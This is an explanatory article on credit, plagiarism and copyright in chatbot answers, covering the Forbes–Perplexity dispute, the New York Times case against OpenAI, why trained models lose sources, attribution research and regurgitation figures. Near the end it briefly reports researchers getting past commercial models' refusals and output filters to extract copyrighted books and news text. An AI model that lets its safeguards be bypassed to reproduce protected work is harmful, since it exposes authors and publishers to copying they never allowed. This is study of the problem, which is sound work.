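# Source attribution and plagiarism in AI answers, and the dispute with news publishers

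## How plagiarism, copyright infringement and missing citations differ

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and AI search engines such as Perplexity answer questions in prose instead of returning a list of links. For current events they draw heavily on journalism, and their answers often leave out who did the reporting, name the wrong outlet, or repeat an article's wording. News publishers object on several grounds, some based on professional ethics and others on law, and an answer can break the rules of one while following those of the other.

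A dispute in June 2024 shows how the three complaints can overlap. On June 6 the business magazine Forbes published an exclusive report on a secretive drone project run by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Perplexity had just launched Pages, a feature that turns a search result into something like an encyclopedia entry, and a page about the drone story soon appeared. Randall Lane, Forbes's chief content officer, told the trade magazine Editor & Publisher that the page had "eerily similar wording", some fragments copied whole, and an illustration from an earlier Forbes story. Perplexity sent the story to subscribers' phones and generated a podcast from the same reporting. The podcast became a YouTube video that, according to Lane in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), outranked everything Forbes had on the subject in Google search.

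Whether Perplexity credited Forbes depends on what counts as credit. Lane said that the page gave none. Semafor reported that John Paczkowski, a Forbes executive editor, wrote at the time that the page did cite Forbes, along with sites that had reblogged the story, but "in the most easily ignored way possible". The Decoder's *It's perplexing how Perplexity's CEO feels about journalism and his own product* reports that small logos linked to the original articles and that the text named no outlet, which helps to reconcile the two accounts.

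Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, replied that the feature had "rough edges" and agreed that sources should be easier to find. He rejected the larger charge, telling O'Brien (2024), in *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*, that his company "never ripped off content from anybody" and was "more of an aggregator". Perplexity made the citations more prominent within about a day. Forbes still sent a legal letter alleging "willful infringement" and demanding that Perplexity remove the articles, hand over the advertising revenue from them, and promise not to use Forbes's content again. More prominent citations could address the complaint about credit, but not the demands about money and permission.

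### The terms

Attribution means telling the reader which source a statement or passage came from. Provenance is the record of where a text or fact came from, whether or not the reader sees it. Perplexity's page had poor attribution but usable provenance, since the links were there. A company can fix this problem by changing its interface, but only if its system recorded the sources.

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or reporting as one's own. It breaches professional norms but is not in itself illegal, and nobody can sue for it, as the law professor Brian Frye points out in *Plagiarism is Not a Crime* (2016). Journalists define it broadly. In *Telling the Truth and Nothing But* (2013), a report supported by ten journalism groups, the American Copy Editors Society called for credit for any information, including facts and statistics, that someone else produced first and that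 is not common knowledge, mainly because plagiarism hides the source from the audience. The ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists wrote in *Plagiarism* that inadvertent copying is no more excusable than deliberate copying, so the norm can be applied to a chatbot without deciding whether software can have intentions.

These codes bind journalists, though, and AI companies have not signed up to them. Lane argued that they should apply to Perplexity because it was "acting like a media company and publishing a story". Srinivas implicitly denied this by calling Perplexity an "aggregator".

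Copyright infringement is a legal wrong. Charest (2020) defines it as violating a copyright holder's exclusive rights, among them the rights to reproduce a work, distribute it, adapt it or display it publicly. The test is permission, and credit hardly enters into it. In the United States, Frye explains, a copyright owner does not have to show that the copier left out the credit, and a copier who gave credit has no defence on that account. (European law does make naming the source a condition of some permitted uses.)

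A missing citation is simpler than plagiarism or copyright infringement, and it doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. For example, a chatbot wrongs nobody by giving the boiling point of water without a source.

### Facts are free, expression is not

Copyright covers a work's expression, meaning its wording and arrangement, but not the facts in it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that the first person to report a fact has discovered it, not created it. To win an infringement case, a copyright owner must show that the defendant copied original elements of the work and that the copying made the two works substantially similar.

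This rule is hard on news organisations, because gathering the facts is usually the expensive part of a story. OpenAI relies on it heavily. "Nobody owns facts", its lawyers wrote in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and people who work hard to find them gain no monopoly over them. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI, applied the rule to ChatGPT's summaries of news articles in 2025. He held that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

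Some paraphrases may still infringe copyright. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a claim by book authors that ChatGPT infringes their copyright when it summarizes their books or outlines sequels. OpenAI answered that these outputs were like the news summaries. The analogy seems weaker for fiction, where the author invented the events. A paraphrase of a news story would also carry more risk if it followed the story's structure and phrasing line by line than if it took only the facts.

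Even someone who copies protected expression may have a defence in fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use:** whether the copy serves a new purpose or stands in for the original, and whether the use is commercial.
- **Nature of the work:** published factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction or unpublished work.
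- **Amount taken:** how much of the work the copier used, and whether the purpose required that much.
- **Effect on the market:** whether the copying harms the market for the original or its value.

Whether the copier named the source is not one of the four fair use factors. The central question in the Times's case is how those factors apply to training a model on news.

### One news report and four answers

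Take an invented example. After months of work a newspaper, the Harbour Courier, reports: "For eleven months the water office kept the lead tests in a locked drawer, while children at fourteen schools drank from taps it knew were bad." Nobody else has the story. The next day the Daily Ledger publishes a rewrite. A user then asks a chatbot about water in the city's schools, and the chatbot might give any of these answers:

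- **Verbatim, without credit:** the Courier's sentence and the five paragraphs that followed it, with no mention of the Courier.
- **Paraphrase, without credit:** "City officials withheld lead test results for 14 schools for 11 months."
- **Paraphrase, with a link:** the same sentence, followed by a small link to the Courier's article.
- **Paraphrase, credited to the wrong outlet:** "According to the Daily Ledger, city officials withheld lead test results for 14 schools for 11 months."

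The verbatim answer is plagiarism under any newsroom code. It also reproduces protected expression without permission, so the chatbot's owner would need a fair use defence, which is harder to make for six paragraphs than for one sentence. Adding "according to the Courier" would barely change the legal position, and its effect on the ethical position is disputed. Frye holds that copying with attribution cannot be plagiarism, while the American Copy Editors Society told broadcasters that credit is no "free pass for the verbatim lifting of copy". Using quotation marks and the Courier's name would satisfy both. The Courier might have a further legal claim if the chatbot's owner had removed the article's byline or copyright notice, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) treated as a separate harm from copying the article.

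Ethics and law differ most clearly over the uncredited paraphrase. It takes only facts, so the Courier has no copyright claim over the sentence, but a newsroom would still object. The Associated Press (AP) tells its staff to attribute facts they have not gathered or confirmed themselves, whether from a newspaper, a broadcaster or a blog, according to Poynter's *AP issues new crediting and attribution guidelines*. Practice is looser. A New York Times editor told Poynter (2014) that there was no simple rule, and that the paper wanted to credit a rival for a big story that nobody would otherwise have known about, but not necessarily for each detail of a running story that many reporters were chasing. The Courier's exclusive clearly deserves credit by that standard.

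Frye argues that academic rules against plagiarism that infringes no copyright do more harm than good, and that people should ignore them. A defender of chatbots could use this argument, but it seems weaker for news, because a reader who cannot see that the Courier is the source cannot judge how far to trust the claim and will not know where to look for a correction.

Adding a link makes no difference under copyright law, but it can matter quite a lot ethically, depending on how visible it is. The Online News Association's *Plagiarism and attribution* leaves open whether a hyperlink is enough or the text must also name the source. *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* reports that the AP is stricter and wants the source named in the body of the story, not only in a link at the end. Forbes's complaint about small logos amounts to the same rule. But Semafor's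 writer noted that news outlets have tolerated rewrites of their work for decades because the links sent readers back. Perplexity's page sent some readers to Forbes, though Lane said only a few.

Under the AP's guidelines, staff also should not use facts from a non-member organisation so often that the agency seems to be "systematically and continuously free riding" on its work, even if they credit it. A chatbot that used the Courier's reporting to answer questions every day would break this rule even if it cited the paper properly.

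The answer that credits the Ledger misstates the source and breaks the AP's rule that credit goes to whoever broke the story. It is not quite plagiarism, because the chatbot does not pass the reporting off as its own. Copyright law again gives the Courier no claim over the wording. Yet the Courier may be worse off than with no citation, because a curious reader goes to the Ledger, and one who checks the link finds a rewrite that appears to confirm the claim. Something similar happened to Forbes. Axios reported that some of the sources on Perplexity's page were only rewrites of Forbes's story.

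These differences concern the words that the user sees. To produce any of the four answers, a company may also have copied the Courier's whole article, either to train a model or to look up the answer. Publishers sue over those copies too, so even a harmless paraphrase can depend on copying whose legality is in dispute.

### Model memory and retrieval

Model memory is what a language model can produce from training alone. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Each article changes the weights slightly, but nothing in them links a particular fact to a particular article. Some source information is lost even before training. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledge that the scripts that extract readable text from web pages may leave out details such as bylines, because these are not useful for training. A model answering from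 memory can still name a source, but it predicts the name in the same way as the rest of the sentence, and the name may be wrong.

In 2024, O'Brien tested a Perplexity feature called Writing, which did not search the web. When asked about the lack of marijuana on the island of Martha's Vineyard, it produced 465 words in the style of a news article, with invented quotations from two real people and no sources. Journalists call this fabrication rather than plagiarism, because there was no original to credit. Srinivas said the feature was minor and more prone to such errors because it was not connected to search.

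Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model. Court papers also call it grounding, RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) or Browse. The software turns the question into a search query, collects passages from the results, and has the model write an answer from them. With retrieval, the system knows the address of every page it has fetched, so sources get lost between that step and the reader. The search may return the Ledger's rewrite instead of the Courier's original. The model may merge several pages into one sentence and attach the wrong link, or the designers may shrink the credit to a logo. Forbes's complaint was about retrieval. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, stressed that the company drew only on a web index that included news articles and did not scrape the internet to train a model.

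### The parties and what they want

The largest case began in 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The federal court in New York has since combined it with suits by book authors and other publishers, including The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, Ziff Davis and regional newspapers connected to MediaNews Group. Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) lists these suits and others against different companies. Dow Jones, the New York Post and three Japanese newspapers have sued Perplexity, and fourteen publishers have sued the Canadian company Cohere. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the news publishers in the New York litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting in November 2026 for a ruling on summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial.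 The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers, as Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

Publishers want credit partly for its own sake and partly because it brings visits from readers who see advertisements or buy subscriptions. The AP's member newspapers had asked for more credit for this reason. With chatbots, credit is less likely to bring those visits. Fortune (2025) reported that many publishers fear losing their audience to AI search engines even when the answers carry citations. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), the plaintiffs in New York have quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying a series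 of links.

Payment and control are separate demands. By December 2025 nearly twenty media groups had licensed their work to OpenAI, while nine regional publishers were suing it and Microsoft for more than $10 billion. The Times was suing OpenAI while licensing its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. It evidently accepts some uses of its work by AI companies, so long as it can set the terms. OpenAI and Microsoft want to learn from public web pages and report the facts in them without asking permission, and they deny that their products replace the Times's journalism. Perplexity has offered publishers a share of its revenue. Columbia Journalism Review noted that most publishers can afford neither a lawsuit nor a negotiated deal, and what they get will depend largely on what the bigger ones win.

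## Why a model's memory keeps no record of its sources

A company that trains a language model can keep a list of the web pages it used, but the finished model contains no such list. The link between a fact and its source breaks in two stages. Text extraction often strips the byline from an article before training begins, and training then combines what the model learns from the article with what it learns from billions of other documents. Researchers have found ways to rebuild part of the link, but most require access to the training data, which the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish.

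### From web page to training text

The previous section's invented example was a Harbour Courier story about lead in school drinking water. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the story's page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. The story's sentences sit among menus, advertisements and tracking scripts. The reporter's name may be in a line under the headline, in a hidden metadata field, or in both. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such files as thousands of lines of code, with authors and titles scattered through them.

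An extractor, another program, then reduces the page to plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that jusText, a common extractor, cuts the page into blocks and guesses which are boilerplate from their length, the density of links in them, and how often they contain very common words such as "the". A byline looks like boilerplate on all three measures because it is short, is often a link and contains hardly any common words. A copyright notice at the foot of the page looks much the same. OpenAI says its own scripts similarly look for the useful block of prose and keep only that.

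The makers of public training sets use different extractors, and the choice matters more than they tended to assume. Li and colleagues ran the same web pages through three extractors and then applied the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived filtering did so with more than one extractor. The choice of extractor can therefore determine whether the Courier's story reaches the model, as well as whether it keeps its byline.

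Two of the complaints against OpenAI allege that the company built WebText, an early training set, with extractors named Dragnet and Newspaper. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised the version from the Center for Investigative Reporting, which says that Dragnet drops footers and copyright notices and usually cannot pick out the author and title. According to the complaint, OpenAI chose not to extract authors and titles with Newspaper either, because it wanted the two programs' output to be consistent. (Whether any of this broke the law is a separate question.)

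After extraction, the company filters out low-quality pages and removes duplicates. Many news outlets publish the same agency story, and the software typically keeps one copy without regard to who did the reporting. That copy may come from a newspaper that only reprinted the story.

A dataset can still keep the source at this point by storing each page's web address in a separate field beside the text, and some public datasets do. But the training software normally reads only the text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and packs them into long sequences with tokens from other pages.

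### What training rewards

The model learns by predicting the next token. For an article that consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the software calculates a loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "For eleven months the water" and the model gives the next word, "office", a probability of 2%. That word adds 3.9 to the loss (minus the natural logarithm of 0.02). If training raises the probability to 3%, the word adds 3.5.

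Every term in the sum scores a guess about wording, and none scores whether the model could name the Courier. If extraction has removed the name, learning it cannot lower the loss. A byline that survived would add a few terms, but it comes before the story, and the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. Training would therefore reward guessing the story from the reporter's name, whereas a reader needs the model to identify the source from the story. A copyright notice at the end is better placed, although it might supply only ten tokens in an article of 800.

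The software then adjusts the weights. It processes a batch of documents together and takes a small step that should lower their average loss:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

B is the number of documents in the batch, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss on document i would change if that weight increased.

The sum in this formula merges the documents. The software adds up the gradients for a batch, changes the weights, discards the gradients, and repeats this for a great many batches. Every document affects the same weights, so no group of weights belongs to the Courier. Recovering one article's contribution from the finished weights is a bit like trying to work out the items on a bill from the total.

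A model can still learn about sources the way it learns anything else, from text that mentions them. Chatbots can tell users that the Washington Post uncovered much of the Watergate scandal because many books and articles say so. Other writers would have to credit the Courier for its story too. If most of them credit the Daily Ledger, which only rewrote the story, the model will probably name the Ledger.

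### Invented references

When asked for a source, a model predicts one as it would any other text. References have a rigid format, so it can write a convincing one for a work that does not exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which favours fluent, plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human ratings can make the problem worse because it tends to penalise "I don't know".

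*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder in 2023, in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely made up. The made-up references always named real journals, and they were more likely to include a hyperlink (18%) than the real references were (5%).

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger test. Naser asked ten commercial models, none of which is a leading model today, for references in four academic fields. The models worked without web search, and Naser checked the 69,557 references they gave against three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models invented references, since 8 of 75 references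 presumed to be invented turned out to exist when Naser had another model search for them.

Several results fit the account of training above. All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for foundational ones, which other texts mention far more often. An earlier study that Naser cites found that GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. When at least three models named the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time, presumably because models trained on overlapping data learn many of the same famous works but invent different references.

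Naser's software found no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any, and Naser concludes that asking for references prompts the models to fabricate them. This is hardly better for newspapers, because it suggests that a chatbot answering from memory will usually give no source at all.

Fabrication rates vary a lot between tests. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark in which 13 models fabricated between 14% and 95% of their citations. All of these tests used academic references. I would not assume that models do better with news, since a local story about a water office gets far fewer mentions than a well-known paper.

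A model can also cite a real article that was not its source. A database search can show that the Courier published the article, but not that the model learned the fact from it.

### Estimating a document's influence

Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out afterwards which documents an output depends on. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the Courier's article and see whether the output became less likely, but this would be extremely expensive for a large commercial model.

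Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. If q is the output in question and z is a training document, removing z would change the loss on q by approximately:

(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

N is the number of training documents. ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the document z and the output q, and their product measures how far the two would move the weights in the same direction. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse corrects for some weights being able to move much further than others with little effect on the loss. A large positive result means that the model would have been less likely to produce q without z. The formula assumes that training ended at a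 minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models, so even an exact calculation would only approximate retraining.

Calculating each training document's influence exactly is not feasible for a large model. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion weights, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts its training data at 3.2 billion documents. The model's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, would have about 10²¹ entries. Storing one gradient per document, at two bytes a number, would take about 200 million terabytes.

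Researchers therefore use approximations. One of these, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the model separately and breaks that layer's part of the Hessian into small matrices that are easy to invert. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as a scalable substitute for the full calculation. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion weights, though they searched only part of the training data.

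TRAK, which researchers at MIT published in 2023, compresses the gradients instead. The core of its score is:

φ(q)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(z) · (1 − p(z))

φ(z) is the gradient for z after a random projection, which shrinks it to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the comparisons between gradients. Φ stacks these short lists for all the training documents, and ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. The last factor gives less weight to documents that the model already predicts well, p(z) being the probability it gives to the correct text. With 4,096 numbers per document, the gradients for OLMo 2 would fit into about 26 terabytes. Somebody would still have to calculate each one, which takes about as much computing as a pass of training over the whole dataset. TRAK also works best when it averages over several separately trained models, and few organisations could afford that for a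 large model.

More recent work tries to trace backwards from a finished output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) nudge the model towards and away from that output and measure how the loss on each training document changes. Their method beat earlier ones on models whose training data they knew, but they still call data attribution "a fundamental open problem".

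Better estimates of influence would not necessarily identify the source a newspaper is looking for, because a document can affect an answer without containing it, for example by making a certain kind of sentence more likely. Tyler Chang and colleagues tested this in *Scalable influence and fact tracing for large language model pretraining* (2025), with a model of 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their gradient method was best at finding the documents that affected the model's predictions, but BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, was better at finding documents that stated the relevant fact.

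Widely reported facts are also hard to trace to a source. If a thousand articles give the date of an election, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even an accurate method would give each an influence close to zero, although the model learned the date from them collectively. The Courier's exclusive is more likely to show a measurable influence, but only until other outlets rewrite it. The formula has no term for who reported a story first, and a hundred rewrites could easily outweigh the original.

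*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim, and that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture. This matters for any scheme that would pay publishers according to their estimated contribution.

### Searching the training data for matching text

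Searching the training data for the words in the answer takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, does this for the OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how relevant they seem to the whole conversation.

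Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then much like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the software halves the remaining range at each step, it needs about 42 steps to find the phrase. Liu and colleagues measured an average delay of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

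In one example, an OLMo model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool highlighted the words and displayed ten training documents that contain them. For most web documents, a user can open the original page and judge whether to trust it. But the tool retrieves at most ten documents for any phrase, chosen at random if there are more. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from any of the documents that mention it, or from all of them.

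Suppose a model repeats the Courier's reporting and writes, "Officials at the water office kept the lead tests in a locked drawer for nearly a year." Eleven consecutive words, from "the water office" to "drawer", match the Courier's sentence, and OLMoTrace would probably find them. If the model instead writes, "City officials withheld lead test results for 14 schools for 11 months," the reporting is the same, but there is no distinctive phrase to match.

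*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar weakness in code. The researchers renamed the variables and other identifiers in code snippets, then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace had an advantage on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared. Paraphrasing a news story should have a similar effect.

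A match between a model's output and a document does not prove that the model learned the text from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The model may have learned the phrase from another copy, or combined common words that happen to match. A long, unusual passage is much better evidence that the model memorised some copy of the text, but it does not show whose copy.

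Outsiders cannot run such a search on a closed training set. OpenAI told the court in New York in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently, and the publishers' lawyers and experts searched it on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In July 2026 the publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that the company had been able to search the data all along and had looked for their articles before the first of them sued. This is the publishers' account, and it relies on testimony from an OpenAI witness, key parts of which are blacked out in the public filing. Still, OLMoTrace shows that a company can search trillions of tokens within seconds if it is willing to build the index.

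### Teaching a model to name its documents

Developers could instead put labels into the training data and teach the model to cite them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* with 100,000 artificial documents, each mixing facts about a few invented people. They labeled each document with parts of those people's surnames. For example, the document that mentions Lora Johnston's job at Microsoft Teams has the label "bro-goo-aus-joh".

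They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents using the ordinary next-token loss, which treated the labels as more text to predict. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to give a label after each answer, and tested it on the other half. The software limited the model to real labels.

The position of the label mattered a great deal. When the label followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for those answers its first choice of label was right 47.3% of the time. With random eight-digit labels, the figure was 39.8%. A label that appeared only once, at the beginning or the end, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model then associates the label with the whole document rather than with each fact in it. However, they got reasonable results from a single label at the end if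 the model first recited the rest of the document.

Repeating the label increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model also needed to see each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real documents, using titles as labels. Their main model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. In one method, which they call passive indexing, they added the title to the end of each passage. In active indexing, they also had other models write a large amount of training text. Some of this text was questions about the contents of a named document, and some combined facts from several documents and cited them. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and general web pages, a citation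 counted as correct if the document supported the statement. For the other two sources, the citation had to name the exact document the question was based on.

| Documents | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents new to the model | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

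Wikipedia articles are easy to cite because their titles are usually the names of their subjects, which a model can guess. For scientific papers, simply adding the title achieved almost nothing. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the papers and zero for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.1 did not have a list of valid titles to choose from, but it illustrates how well a model can learn a fact without learning where it came from.

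Even with active indexing, about two-thirds or more of the citations were wrong, which is far too many for a news product. Results improved with larger models and with more of the extra text, and were still improving when that text reached 16 times the size of the original documents. Nobody is likely to do this for an entire web-scale dataset. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, and a company could presumably do the same for newspapers whose work it has licensed.

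### Would keeping the byline have helped?

These experiments bear on an argument in the New York case. The publishers contend that if OpenAI had kept bylines and copyright notices in its training data, ChatGPT would have reproduced them along with the articles' text. In its September 2026 motion, OpenAI replied that the publishers' experts had neither run an experiment to support this nor cited "a single third-party study" suggesting it. The publishers filed a 76-page opposition on October 23, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

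OpenAI's point is about what the experts cited, so other research may still be relevant. The work on source labels is fairly close to the question. I think it shows that a model can learn to give a source after reciting a text, but that keeping the label in the data is usually not enough to teach it this.

In a side experiment on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues gave their models the text of a document and checked whether the model's first choice of title was correct. After passive indexing, the model named the right title 27.0% of the time when given the whole document and 5.8% when given part of it. Repeating the training data more often raised these figures to 74.6% and 10.6%, and active indexing raised them to 95.2% and 72.8%. The results for partial documents seem closer to the dispute, because the outputs in the Times's complaint were excerpts. The U.S. District Court for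 the Southern District of New York observed in 2025 that notices might well have remained in the training data but not appeared in such excerpts.

The publishers could fairly object that a newspaper's name is easier to learn than a unique title, because the same name would appear in many thousands of articles. Larger models also did better in these tests, and the models in ChatGPT have far more than 7 billion weights. But ChatGPT does not choose from a list of valid sources, and a byline is usually at the top of an article, where Khalifa's labels worked poorly. None of these experiments used real bylines or copyright notices.

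OpenAI's view that such details are not useful for training is also debatable, at least for web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the rest. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that similar labels made models worse at some tasks in experiments with artificial languages, particularly when the prompt was short. These studies measured the models' performance, not whether they could cite sources.

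Researchers could test the publishers' claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same articles, one with bylines and notices left in and one with them removed. They would then prompt both copies until they reproduced passages, and count how often the correct name appeared. The test would be informative even with a model smaller than ChatGPT's, and either side could pay for it.

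## When models reproduce articles word for word

Training merges what a model learns from billions of documents, but the model can still repeat some passages word for word, or nearly so. This is called regurgitation. How often it happens is one of the main factual disputes in the New York case, and the answer depends heavily on whether one counts what users see or what a determined expert can extract from the model.

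*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its weights hold the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to produce that text, and memorised text is extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability P that it produces a particular passage is a product:

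P = p(s₁ | c) · p(s₂ | c, s₁) · … · p(sₙ | c, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. If training has raised each probability to 99%, the chance is 61%. At 90% it is only 0.5%, but someone who tries 100 times has a 40% chance of seeing the passage at least once. An expert who sends millions of prompts can therefore find text that ordinary users almost never see.

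Researchers require a long match before they call a text memorised, because a short one may be a common phrase or repeat something in the prompt. Cooper gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. That minimum is a standard for proving memorisation, not for judging plagiarism or infringement. The Harbour Courier's sentence about the locked drawer has 26 words, so a chatbot could copy all of it without reaching the minimum.

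### What makes copying more likely

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021. In 2023 they found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of times a text appears in the training data, as *Memorization* (2025) recounts.

Repeated copies in the training data make word-for-word reproduction more likely because each one pushes the model's weights in the same direction. One pass over the Courier's sentence might raise the probability of a word from 2% to 3%, while several hundred passes could make it nearly certain. In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) similarly explains that a model trained on an often-quoted passage hundreds of times may treat it as a common pattern of the language. A larger model can store more such details, and a long prompt that matches the original text rules out most other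 continuations.

In news, models are most likely to reproduce agency stories that many papers reprint and famous passages that other writers quote. The Courier's exclusive is at less risk, even if a hundred outlets rewrite it, because the rewrites repeat its facts in different words.

### Recent results

Much of the recent research uses books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download, moving a window along each text to see which parts a model had memorised. The amount memorised varied by model and by book. In the most extreme case Cooper describes, researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to produce the whole of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim. But a model may memorise parts of one plaintiff's work and none of another's, so a result like this proves little about any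 particular newspaper.

Commercial models are harder to test because companies train them to refuse such requests and screen their output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had got past these safeguards but had not tried to extract long copyrighted texts. Cooper concludes that some commercial models have also memorised "enormous amounts" of copyrighted material.

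Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr and colleagues gave a version of ChatGPT additional training, known as fine-tuning, and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles from it. The experiment is good evidence of what OpenAI's training left in the weights. It is poor evidence of what ordinary users see, because the public did not use the fine-tuned model.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another fine-tuning study, claimed that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, pools them over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and relies on prompts that may give away some of the wording. The study also found matches of hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Would-be plaintiffs have asked Cooper about using the study in court, where the long passages would help them more than the percentages.

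Memorisation can matter legally even if no user sees the text, as it did in a Munich ruling on song lyrics.

### How often ChatGPT regurgitates news

The most detailed figures for news come from the summary judgment brief OpenAI filed in September 2026. They all concern the articles the publishers are suing over.

| Test | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real chats | 24 verbatim cases (0.00012%) | 20 million conversations |
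| The publishers' experts searched real chats | 0.000002% to 0.00011% | Conversations |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 random articles | None | More than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying from 19 articles, with over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% on average | The text of those articles |
| The publishers' experts tried to force copying, with over 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of articles | The articles of the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis |
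| The same forced tests | Under 4.4% on average | The text of the articles that yielded anything |

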